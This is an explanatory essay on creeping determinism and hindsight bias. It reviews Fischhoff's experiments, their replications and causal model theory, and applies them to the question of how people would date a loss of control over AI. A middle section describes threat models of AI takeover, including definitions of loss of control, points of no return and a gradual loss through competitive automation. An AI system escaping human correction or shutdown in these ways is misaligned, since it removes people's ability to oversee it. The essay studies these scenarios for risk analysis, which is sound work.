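# Creeping determinism: why outcomes look inevitable afterwards, and what that means for dating a loss of control over AI

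## What creeping determinism is, and why it matters for dating a loss of control over AI

Creeping determinism is the tendency to see an outcome, once it has happened, as having been more inevitable than it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the term in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. It is one part of what psychologists now call hindsight bias. It matters when people try to say when a disaster became unavoidable, because they nearly always know how things ended.

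Much of the research goes back to one example, Japan's surprise air attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that did much of its work for the military, set out to explain the surprise in her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She found that the United States had plenty of information. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, in a passage quoted at the start of the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*. The difficulty was picking out the few reports that mattered.

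According to *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the war, both service secretaries, the Chief of Staff and the War Plans Division had pointed to the danger to Hawaii from time to time. But during the autumn of 1941 officials in Washington came to expect the first attack much nearer to Japan, and for months there was doubt that America would be a main target at all. Many officials thought Japan was waiting for a chance to attack Siberia. After 7 December the same reports looked different. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote, in lines that Fischhoff later quoted, but before the event it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

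People soon find it hard to recall how things looked before they knew the outcome. Less than three years after the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter (1965) remarked in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* that the atmosphere of September and October 1962 was already almost as hard to recall as that of the weeks before Pearl Harbor, more than two decades earlier.

### The terms

Outcome knowledge means knowing, or having heard, how an event turned out. People who judge a situation without it make a foresight judgment, while people who look back on the situation with it make a hindsight judgment. The difference depends much more on what people know than on when the event happened. Fischhoff pointed out that a past event can be as opaque as a future one to someone who doesn't know how it ended. For example, a reader halfway through an account of a forgotten border war, who doesn't know who won, is still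 making foresight judgments.

Hindsight bias is the general name for the ways that knowing an outcome distorts people's later judgments towards it. Roese and Vohs (2012), who counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it, described it as an inability to recapture the feeling of uncertainty that came before an event. Klein, Hegarty and Fischhoff (2017) use a common short definition, in which people who know that something has happened see it as more likely, more inevitable or more predictable than they did beforehand. Creeping determinism concerns inevitability, which is different from likelihood and predictability. Someone can be convinced afterwards that a war was bound to break out without believing that they could have predicted it.

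Fischhoff distinguished creeping determinism from philosophical determinism, which is a conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Creeping determinism affects people who don't hold that belief, and they mostly fail to notice it. A philosophical determinist applies the belief to every event, including future ones, but can consistently say that nobody in November 1941 had good grounds for expecting an attack on Hawaii, because an event may be fixed in advance without anyone being in a position to know it. So even if determinism is true, it doesn't justify reporting that the outcome looked likely at the time.

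Outcome bias is a related error in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if it was sound given what the decision-maker knew. People can make this error even when they remember correctly how uncertain the outcome was.

### Where the idea came from

Historians had noticed the effect before psychologists measured it. Fischhoff drew on Georges Florovsky in naming it. Florovsky held that a tendency toward determinism is built into the method of looking back. He wrote that events seem, in retrospect, to unfold in a regular line and by an inner necessity, so that we get the impression that "it really could not have happened ...".

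The other starting point was "Why I do not attend case conferences" (1973), an essay by the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl. It catalogued the bad reasoning he had met when colleagues gathered to discuss patients. One item, as Maria Konnikova recounts in Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, was the habit of claiming, once a case had resolved, to have known all along how it would go. Meehl found this irritating but had no name for it. Fischhoff was then a graduate student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were beginning their work on the mental shortcuts behind judgment. He and his fellow students read Meehl's essay together, according to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016).

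Konnikova writes that Fischhoff came across the essay a few years after it was published, but he was already collecting people's forecasts of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in early 1972, the year before the essay's publication date. Either the students saw a draft, or they collected the forecasts before reading the essay. In his introduction to the papers on *Hindsight bias* in his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff reports that Meehl inspired his doctoral dissertation and that Wohlstetter strongly influenced it. He read her book as an analysis of how the bias led people to blame Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that noise had hidden from them.

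Psychologists had already found hints of this bias. People reinterpret the life stories of those with a psychiatric or criminal label so that the label seems inevitable, and they search the details of accidents for a pattern that would make the accidents seem predictable. Fischhoff thought this evidence was too indirect, too anecdotal or too mixed up with emotion to establish the bias. People learn something real when they find out what happened, so a higher estimate of an outcome's likelihood might reflect only that learning. He devised tasks that could separate the bias from the learning. In the first, people who had heard that an outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not.

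He also thought it mattered for reasons beyond fairness to Admiral Kimmel. If the past seems to have held few surprises, people have little reason to revise the beliefs they take into the future. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his look back at the 1975 paper, Fischhoff warns that in the extreme "a seemingly surprise-free past" could portend "a surprise-full future".

### Loss of control and the point of no return

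Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. Nobody has established a date for such a loss, so any claim about how later writers would date it is an inference from other kinds of event.

Published definitions of loss of control over AI agree that humans no longer control the system, but differ on whether they could regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence for policymakers, focuses on severe scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization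 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term less strictly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) observed in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that this wording does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible.

The two wordings can give very different dates. Under the European wording, control is lost on the day the off switch stops working reliably, while under the Singapore wording it is lost only when there is no clear way to regain it, which could be much later. People might learn that they had reached that stage only by trying to regain control and failing.

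In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control is never simply present or absent, but depends on who holds it and at what level. A shipping firm might lose control of daily scheduling and still decide which routes to serve, or it might stay in control while its customers do not. On their account, the potential for some loss of control has long existed, at levels of AI far below superintelligence. Anyone who asks when humanity lost control would therefore also have to specify which people lost it and what they lost control of.

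A point of no return is the moment after which nothing people can still do would prevent the outcome, and it can come well before the outcome is visible. In his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people planning their work should care about this date rather than the day an AI takes charge. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still in isolation, nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and rivals will soon build and release their own. No AI has taken over yet, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late, even if the takeover itself takes years.

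His version is looser than the strict definition, since he counts the day on which a particular group, those working to reduce the risk, loses most of its influence. This makes it easier to see that a point of no return depends on which actions are considered and who can take them. A legislature may still be able to halt a project long after its engineers have lost any say in it, in which case the legislature's point of no return comes later than the engineers'.

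Political will blurs the boundary further. The essay *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn the systems off but not enough geopolitical will remains to do it. One reader questioned whether this marks a point at all, since will may be absent now and return later. The essay's author replied that the term applies only once no independent will to govern is left. This answers the objection but makes the term very hard to apply at the time, because a lull in political will and its permanent end would look much the same to people living through them.

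### Why the date would probably come afterwards

Under this definition, a loss of control can only be dated in hindsight. Anyone who says during the events that it is already too late is making a forecast, which a later success would refute. People have to wait for the outcome before they can look for the last moment at which something would have stopped it, and by then they all know the outcome.

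According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control would most likely emerge gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen. Companies replace human managers with AI because a firm that refuses falls behind its competitors, and armed forces automate for a similar reason. After enough such steps, essential infrastructure cannot run without the systems, and switching them off would take away people's livelihoods. No one ever consciously decides to surrender authority. Each step would look like an ordinary business or procurement decision at the time, and people could identify it as the decisive one only after seeing what followed. Kokotajlo allows that a gradual loss may have begun years ago.

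People also can't count on a warning at the right moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is hard to assess the thresholds at which AI models would be likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory. Even with agreed thresholds, it is difficult to tell when models have crossed them, because capabilities may combine in ways nobody yet understands. Stix and colleagues add that without a common definition of loss of control, early warning signs are hard to identify, and people may raise false alarms over lesser events.

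Some losses of control might be abrupt. Both the Singapore document and *Superintelligence Strategy* include cases in which somebody deliberately releases a powerful system, which would happen at a specific time and place. But the release may not be the point of no return. That point could come later, if people could still contain the system for another month, or earlier, if so many groups already had the means to release one that stopping this group would only have delayed the outcome. People at the time could therefore know exactly when the release happened, while the point of no return would still have to be dated in hindsight.

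Those people would also be a selected group. The most severe level on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, "strict" loss of control, means human extinction, which would leave no humans to write its history. Human accounts could come only from less severe losses, which people either eventually contained at great cost or went on living under.

### Three dates that can pass for one

"When did we lose control?" can mean at least three things: when the outcome became unavoidable, when people could have foreseen it, or when anyone did foresee it.

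Someone may foresee a loss of control years before others could have, and years before it becomes unavoidable. Suppose that in 2050 a country finds it cannot withdraw the AI systems that run its ports and payments, although they have begun to act against its interests. An engineer predicted this in a 2036 memo. By 2040, enough test results were public to persuade a careful reader. The outcome became unavoidable only in 2044, because until then the country still employed people who could run everything by hand, and keeping them on would have preserved a way out. A historian who knows what happened in 2050 and finds the memo may well write that the outcome was unavoidable from 2036. That account would overlook the eight years in which the country could still have prevented it by keeping those staff.

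The order of the dates matters as much as the dates themselves. In this case, people could have acted on good public evidence from 2040 to 2044, and anyone hoping to do better next time would want to know what happened in those four years. If the outcome had become unavoidable in 2038, before that evidence was available, nobody could have used it to prevent the outcome, and there would be much less reason to blame anyone for failing to act.

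Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Documents can show who foresaw what, and when they wrote it down. Judging what people could have foreseen requires settling whose foresight is at issue and what information had reached them. Dating when an outcome became unavoidable requires a claim about what would have happened if people had acted differently, which archives can't settle. At Pearl Harbor, the papers show that senior officials had raised the danger to Hawaii. Whether they should have expected the attack that December is still debatable, because Wohlstetter argued that the signals pointed several ways at once. Neither point establishes the last hour at which an American alert or a Japanese change of plan would have averted the disaster.

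Creeping determinism most directly affects judgments about when the loss of control became unavoidable, the question with the least documentary evidence. It then affects the other questions because, as Fischhoff argued, people who do not notice that knowing the outcome has changed their view tend to assume that the inevitability they now see was largely apparent beforehand. The engineer's memo would reinforce that assumption. But one correct memo is weak evidence of what people in general could have foreseen, since the same files may hold fifty others predicting failures that never happened.

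## Fischhoff's experiments and the attempts to repeat them

To show that people make this mistake, Fischhoff had to find out how likely an outcome looks to someone who hasn't heard about it. People who already know the outcome can't reliably estimate this, so he compared different people. Everyone in his first experiment read the same 150-word description of an event, approximately, and a list of four possible outcomes. The Before group read nothing more. Four After groups each read one extra sentence presenting one of those outcomes as what had really happened. Fischhoff handed out the questionnaires at random, so a consistent difference between the groups had to come from that sentence.

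Only one ending was true, so three of the four After groups read a false one. If everyone had read the true ending, a critic could have argued that the passage pointed towards it all along and that the extra sentence merely helped people see this. That argument can't hold for all four groups, because the same passage can't point towards four incompatible endings at once.

### The first experiment

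Fischhoff used four events: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases, "Mrs Dewar" and "George". He wanted events familiar enough for people to reason about and obscure enough that they wouldn't know the outcome. His participants were students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the University of the Negev in Beersheba. He ran the Gurkha and Atlanta events twice each, with different groups of students, for a total of six runs and 24 comparisons between a Before group and an After group.

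The Gurkha passage, which Fischhoff took from a history of nineteenth-century Britain, gives readers reasons to expect several different endings. The Gurkhas were raiding the northern frontier of Bengal, and the British governor-general, Hastings, decided to deal with them once and for all. They had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the ground suited their tactics. The older British commanders knew only the warfare of the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". After reading the passage, students estimated the probability of each of the four endings, with the figures adding up to 100%.

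The averages for the English-speaking students in Jerusalem were:

| Ending | Before group | After group that read this ending | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The last column puts the shifts on a common scale by using odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For a British victory, the Before group's odds were 33.8 to 66.2, or 0.51, and the After group's were 57.2 to 42.8, or 1.34, so the one extra sentence multiplied the odds by about 2.6. Odds are more informative than percentage points here because a rise from 12% to 27% is a much bigger change of mind than a rise from 45% to 60%, although both are 15 points.

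Across all 24 comparisons, the multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. Fischhoff wrote that reporting an outcome roughly doubles its perceived likelihood, but strictly it doubles the odds. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 10% to 18%, 50% to 67%, or 80% to 89%.

All 24 shifts went in the direction Fischhoff had predicted, and 22 were statistically significant on their own, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The largest rise, 23.4 points, was for the British victory, so anyone who knows the experiment only through that example will overestimate the effect. The sixteen shifts he printed average 13.5 points, so the eight he left out to save space were weaker on average.

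He also found that less likely outcomes had larger multipliers. This fits the idea that a surprising ending makes people rethink more, but part of the pattern could be an artefact. The calculation divides by the Before group's odds, and each group had only about 20 people. If a Before group happened to give an outcome unusually low estimates, the outcome would look unlikely and its multiplier would be large, even if surprise had no effect.

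Fischhoff accepted that some of the rise might reflect real learning, and pointed out that nobody can establish the correct probability of a unique event such as the Gurkha war. The first experiment therefore shows a change in judgment but can't by itself show an error.

### Inflated odds, but rarely certainty

Very few After participants thought the reported outcome had been bound to happen, although the word "determinism" suggests that they did. Only 2.1% of them gave that outcome a probability of 100%, compared with none in the Before groups. After participants also ruled out the other endings somewhat more often, giving 11.5% of those endings a probability of zero, against 8.0% in the Before groups.

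The averages are just as far from certainty. Of the sixteen After groups whose figures Fischhoff printed, only three gave the ending they had read a probability above 50%. The students who read that the Gurkha war ended in a stalemate with a peace settlement gave that ending an average probability of 27.0%. The outcome had become less surprising to them, but they still thought a British victory more likely, at 33.0%.

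Anyone who names a point of no return for control over AI is claiming that the outcome was certain from then on. Nothing in the experiment suggests that knowing the outcome is enough to make most people claim this. Judging by these results, a more typical error would be to think that the odds of keeping control in some earlier year were about half what they seemed to informed people at the time. That error could still move the date a long way if a writer treats "very likely lost" as "lost".

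### The same facts take on a different weight

Fischhoff also divided each passage into separate facts and asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact had been in determining the outcome. The ratings depended heavily on the ending they had read. The clearest case is the statement that officers learned caution after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who knew no ending rated its relevance 4.28. Those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, their highest rating for any fact, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

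If the British won, the reverses look like the lesson that made victory possible, while if they lost, the caution evidently came to nothing. But nearly all of the difference comes from students told that the British won. Students told that the Gurkhas won gave a rating hardly lower than students told no outcome.

Knowing the outcome did not make the facts seem more relevant overall. It raised some ratings and lowered others, so each group of students ended up with its own list of important facts. Participants in the After condition also reported relying less on the passage, and more on what they already knew about the world, than those in the Before condition. So two historians who agree on every fact in the record could still disagree about which ones mattered, and a third who didn't know the ending might pick out different facts from both.

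### Asking people to set the ending aside

Fischhoff's second experiment tested whether people know how learning the ending has affected their judgment, a question the first had left open. He gave 80 students at the University of the Negev the same passages, each with one ending, and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Psychologists call this a hypothetical design. It provides a standard for error, because people who can set the ending aside should give the same answers, on average, as people who never read it.

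The students mostly failed to do so. In 13 of 16 comparisons they gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the Before group had, by 9.2 points on average, which was not significantly different from the 10.8 points in the first experiment. Taken as a whole, their answers were also closer to those of people who had used the ending freely than to those of people who had never read it. They claimed foresight about individual facts as well. Students who had read of a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the sharp reverses without knowing the outcome.

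In the second experiment, Fischhoff reused his Before figures from the first, and for the Atlanta and George events these came from students at a different university. Some of the difference might therefore have been between the groups of students, a weakness that summaries usually leave out. But comparisons within the second experiment also show the bias. Students who had read one ending of George's therapy thought they would have given it a 41.8% chance, while classmates who had read one of the other three endings put the same outcome at between 18% and 25%.

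The Gurkha event showed almost no effect in this experiment. The Before group gave a British victory a probability of 29.4%, and students who were trying to ignore that ending gave it 29.8%. For two of the other Gurkha endings, students who had been told the ending gave it a slightly lower probability than the Before group did. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for this other than sampling error.

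In the third experiment, 94 students had to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. This time Fischhoff included a comparison group that made the same guess without having read any ending. Students who had read an ending guessed that the others had given it a higher probability than the comparison group did, by 8.7 points on average and in 14 of 16 cases. For a British victory, the guess was 39.4% among students told of that ending and 26.4% in the comparison group. People thus credited strangers with the same foresight they credited to themselves, which is the error a critic makes in deciding that officials "must have seen" a disaster coming.

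This experiment also supports Fischhoff's explanation of the weak Gurkha result. The average shift across the Gurkha event's four endings was about 1 point in the second experiment and about 9 in the third. The shift for the Mrs Dewar case fell from about 13 points to about 4, while the shift for George stayed at around 14. Groups of about 20 people give very unstable results for any single event. The evidence for the bias is how consistently the shifts go in the same direction across many events and endings. Any one figure, including the well-known 57.2%, deserves much less trust.

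### What people remembered predicting about Nixon

None of these students had made a real prediction that they could misremember. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth collected real predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. (Popular accounts sometimes wrongly attribute the Gurkha experiment to this study, as a reader pointed out in a comment on LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* page.) Before the trips, Israeli students estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each visit, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The researchers did not mention that they would come back.

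When Fischhoff and Beyth came back, they presented the same outcomes in a different order and asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given before. They told students who couldn't remember a figure to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth relied on these beliefs rather than on the press, because the students often disagreed with the newspapers and with one another. This is a memory design, in which people make a prediction, learn the outcome and then recall their prediction. Its advantage is that researchers can compare each person's recollection with the exact number that person wrote down earlier.

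About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with only 57% tending to remember giving lower probabilities than they had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may hardly notice when something fails to happen. They also noted that the two trips produced less than many observers had expected, so some students may have remembered being surprised by what did not occur.

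The bias seemed to become more common with time. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students showed it after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers summarised the size of the distortion with two straight lines. Where *x* is the probability that students originally gave, in per cent, the typical remembered probability was

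- 54 + 0.37*x* for events that they believed had happened, and
- 7 + 0.63*x* for events that they believed had not.

These lines imply that a student who had given two events a 20% chance each would remember giving about 61% to the one that happened and about 20% to the one that did not. If the student had given both events 50%, the remembered figures would be about 73% and 39%. For events that happened, the remembered figure is higher than the original at every starting point up to about 86%, and slightly lower above that. These values are rough, since some of the points behind the lines rest on five or fewer judgments.

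Such memories made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students later reported that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But when Fischhoff and Beyth sorted the events by the probabilities students remembered giving, hardly any event below 30% had happened. A student who checked their own forecasts from memory would have found almost no major failures.

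The results call for some caution because only 53% of those who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire, and even with replies by post the main analysis covers 116 people. But the researchers also asked students who had never made a prediction what they would have said before the trips. For events they believed had happened, about two thirds of these students were biased in the same direction, compared with the typical forecasts of the students who had made predictions. Writing down a prediction therefore did little to protect people from the bias when they later had to recall the prediction without looking at it.

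The two designs measure different things. In their review *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) separated distorted judgments of how probable an event was from distorted memories of one's own earlier answers. Creeping determinism is a distortion of the first kind. A historian writing about a disaster is usually in the same position as the people in a hypothetical design, because few historians recorded a forecast beforehand and many were not alive at the time.

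### How large the effect is on average

Researchers have since run many more studies, and meta-analyses have combined their results statistically. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher estimate. They called this small and thought the bias might be less worrying than the literature assumed. They calculated that it might lead at most 7% to 27% of people to make a different decision, and possibly none. The maximum depends on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome information people receive.

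*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished. It used a different measure, *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The average *d* was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.36 to 0.42.

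The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it above the average rating of people who don't. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. In Fischhoff's first experiment the share was slightly over 70%, so his result was larger than the later average, but not by a wide margin.

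Neither average is an estimate of creeping determinism, however, because many studies of hindsight bias use "almanac questions", which are general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People estimate the height, learn that it is 300 metres, and then remember their estimate as closer to 300 than it was. They don't come to think that the tower was bound to be 300 metres high. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories, which are the relevant material for judging how a disaster came about. An average for studies of real events and case histories alone would presumably be below 0.39.

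Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. This is a reason not to assume that the bias is stronger for a catastrophe because more is at stake. But it doesn't show that the bias would be weak in that case, since the outcomes in these studies were far smaller in scale than a loss of control over AI.

### Two replications with different results

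If researchers tend to publish positive results, a meta-analysis of those results will give too high an average. A better check is to repeat the original experiment with many more people. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, did this for Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as a successful replication. It reports an average *d* of 0.60 with 890 participants, well above the figure from either meta-analysis.

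Their second study repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge scientific findings. In that experiment, people who had seen a result thought it more likely to come up again than did people who considered it as one of several possibilities. According to the atlas's entry for *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.40 with 608 participants. This supports the wider idea that known results look more predictable, but it isn't a second replication of the 1975 paper.

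In a Brazilian study, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated Fischhoff's experiment with 431 people. They preregistered it, meaning they publicly committed to a plan before collecting the data. By contrast, they found no significant difference between the judgments of people who knew an ending and people who did not. They also tested whether people with more symptoms of depression showed a stronger bias, as some earlier memory studies with emotional outcomes had suggested, and found no association. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12. They concluded that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly.

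The study's abstract gives the confidence interval for its *d* of 0.12 as 0.07 to 0.37. An interval for *d* is normally roughly symmetric around the estimate, but the midpoint of this one is 0.22, so at least one of the three figures is probably a misprint. As printed, the interval excludes zero, which would mean that the pooled data show a small hindsight bias. If the lower limit is missing a minus sign, the interval includes zero and the data are compatible with no bias. The Brazilian participants therefore seem to have shown a small effect or none.

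The atlas counts a second failure, attributed to Pinto (2024). This is probably not independent evidence. Like Seda and colleagues, Pinto combined Fischhoff's experiment with a test of depressive symptoms, and the sentence reporting the main result is almost word for word the one in their abstract. The two reports may well describe the same participants. Unless someone shows that the samples were separate, the count should be one large success and one large failure.

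### Why the results might differ

Chance does not convincingly explain the gap. The upper limit of the Brazilian interval, 0.37, is well below 0.60. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among a Before group and four After groups, each had about 86 people, and an ordinary test would have detected a true effect of 0.60 more than nine times in ten. But the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because the comparisons from four endings and several events can be combined in many ways. A different choice could account for part of the gap.

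The materials could account for more of it. If a passage suits one ending too well, people who read that ending have little room to raise their estimate, and translation or adaptation can change how plausible each ending seems. The ending is also only one sentence long, and participants who skim past it have no outcome knowledge to bias them. The neutral outcomes that Seda and colleagues point to as a difference from earlier work on depression can't easily explain why their study found so little bias overall, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects with neutral outcomes, and Chen and colleagues were repeating the same experiment.

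The participants may also differ. The closest parallel is *Hindsight Bias Around the World*, a study of 225 internet users on four continents, which reports a large bias of similar size in every sample except the German and Dutch participants, who showed none. That exception may reflect the questions used rather than immunity to the bias. In a small follow-up with 35 people in China and 20 in Germany, the less surprising items produced hindsight bias and the more surprising ones did not. How surprising an answer is depends on what people already know and expect, so the same questionnaire can produce different results in two countries even if people in both think in the same way.

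Earlier comparisons between countries don't form a clear pattern. One found more bias among Koreans than among North Americans. Another found marginally less among Japanese people than among Canadians in a hypothetical design, and no difference when people had to recall their own estimates. If culture had a strong and simple effect, these results should agree more closely. Differences in how surprising the material was would explain the disagreement more easily, and might also explain why the judgments of Brazilian readers barely changed after a story about an unfamiliar event. To test this, researchers would have to measure how surprising each ending is to people in each country before comparing how much it shifts their judgments.

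## How explaining an outcome makes it seem inevitable

When an outcome surprises people, they look for an explanation. According to the leading account of creeping determinism, the explanation they find does more to make the outcome seem inevitable than the outcome itself does. To test this, researchers had to separate the impression of inevitability from the other effects of hindsight.

### Three changes that don't always go together

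For about three decades, most researchers assumed that hindsight bias was a single tendency that they could measure in different ways. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, argued that there are three. An inevitability impression is the belief that the circumstances were bound to produce the outcome, and a foreseeability impression is the belief that one could have predicted it. Memory distortion is recalling an earlier estimate as closer to the outcome than it was, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did with their estimates about Nixon's trips.

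Memory distortion, impressions of foreseeability and impressions of inevitability seem to arise from different processes. Memory distortion depends, as with any memory, on how well people took in their original estimate and how long ago they made it. Some researchers regard it as a by-product of useful learning. Impressions of foreseeability depend on how people judge their own thinking. If an answer feels easy, they may conclude that they already knew it. Bernstein and colleagues mention an experiment in which people showed hindsight bias more often when the questions appeared in easy-to-read colours. Impressions of inevitability depend on the causal model, a person's mental account of which earlier facts produced the outcome. Someone can therefore remember their election forecast perfectly and still be convinced that the result was inevitable, as von der Beck (2018) points out in *I knew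 it all along*.

Blank and colleagues tested the distinction with political elections. In three studies, memory distortions and foreseeability impressions usually differed in size and sometimes went in opposite directions. How far people misremembered their forecasts was also essentially unrelated to how foreseeable they thought the result had been. A fourth study found a similar separation between memory distortions and inevitability impressions. The changes in opposite directions are much stronger evidence for the distinction than the missing correlations, because measures of an individual's hindsight bias are sometimes unreliable, as Blank, Musch and Pohl noted, and unreliable measures correlate poorly even when they reflect the same thing.

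The clearest example is Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games. Blank and Nestler (2006), in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, questioned 101 people online. Those who had favoured the bid and committed themselves to it, and so took its failure personally, tended to see the failure as both inevitable and unforeseeable. These beliefs are compatible, because a disappointed supporter might decide that the Olympic committee would never have chosen so small a city and that nobody in Leipzig could have known this.

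The study can't show that disappointment caused both impressions, because people had chosen whether to support the bid. Supporters had presumably been more hopeful than others, and they may have called the failure unforeseeable only because it surprised them.

Experiments by Nestler, Blank and Egloff (2010) avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers controlled what people learned. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, summarise two of the results. Outcomes seemed more inevitable when a meaningful explanation was available, and people who lost money on a fictitious purchase of risky shares rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than they had before. Roese and Vohs regard these experiments as a first step and say there is little evidence on how the components relate.

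They also propose that the components form a hierarchy, in which people who believe they foresaw an event tend to think it was inevitable, but people who think it was inevitable do not necessarily believe they foresaw it. This is only a tendency, since someone can foresee that a defeat is likely without thinking it certain. The lack of a reverse link matters to anyone collecting testimony about a disaster, because a witness who insists that nobody could have seen it coming may still be convinced that it was bound to happen, and so may be subject to creeping determinism.

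### From an outcome to a causal model

In *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, Nestler, Blank and Von Collani (2008) introduced causal model theory to explain creeping determinism in particular. According to the theory, when people learn of an outcome, especially one they did not expect, they want to know why it happened. They search what they have read and what they already know for earlier facts that could have caused it. Because they search with the outcome in mind, they mostly find facts that fit it. They then consider how well each fact explains the outcome, and give more weight to the facts that fit and less to the others. The finished causal model contains little that could have led to a different outcome, so the actual one looks necessary.

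Separate evidence supports several of these steps. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Louie (2005) in which people learned that a company's shares had either risen or fallen. Their thoughts afterwards mostly fitted the result they had read. In a study by Carli (1999), people read about a romantic encounter, and some of them also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who knew of the rape misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted it. People searching for causes can therefore recall details that were never in the record.

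Fischhoff's relevance ratings had already suggested that how much weight people give a fact depends on the outcome they are told. Nestler and von Collani (2008) linked this change to inevitability in *Hindsight Bias and the Activation of Counterfactual Mind-Sets*. Before reading about an event and its outcome, some participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences, including conditional ones such as "if she had left earlier, she would have caught the train". They later rated the outcome as more inevitable than did people who had not done the exercise or people who had not read the outcome. They also rated one earlier fact as a stronger cause, and this statistically accounted for the rise in inevitability. Counterfactual sentences without an "if" clause had no such effect, so the rise seems to have come from practice in linking a cause to a result.

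The last step, from identifying a cause to thinking the outcome had to happen, involves a mistake that Dawes (1993) analysed. People can see before an event that one cause may have many effects and one effect many causes. Once they know the outcome, as Roese and Vohs explain his argument, they focus on it and trace its causes, losing sight of what else those causes might have produced. When a dry year brings a poor harvest, the drought seems to have made it inevitable, even if farmers had adequate harvests in other dry years.

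A causal model can be correct and still give a false idea of how likely the outcome was. Smoking may well have caused a particular smoker's lung cancer, yet most smokers never develop the disease. To know how likely an outcome was, people would need to know how often the same causes led to something else. They can't count such cases for an event that has happened only once.

Nestler and colleagues distinguish two ways people might settle on a cause. They could look for covariation, by noticing what is present when an outcome occurs and absent when it doesn't, or for a mechanism that would lead from the cause to the outcome. Unique events have few comparable cases, so people may have only a plausible mechanism to go on.

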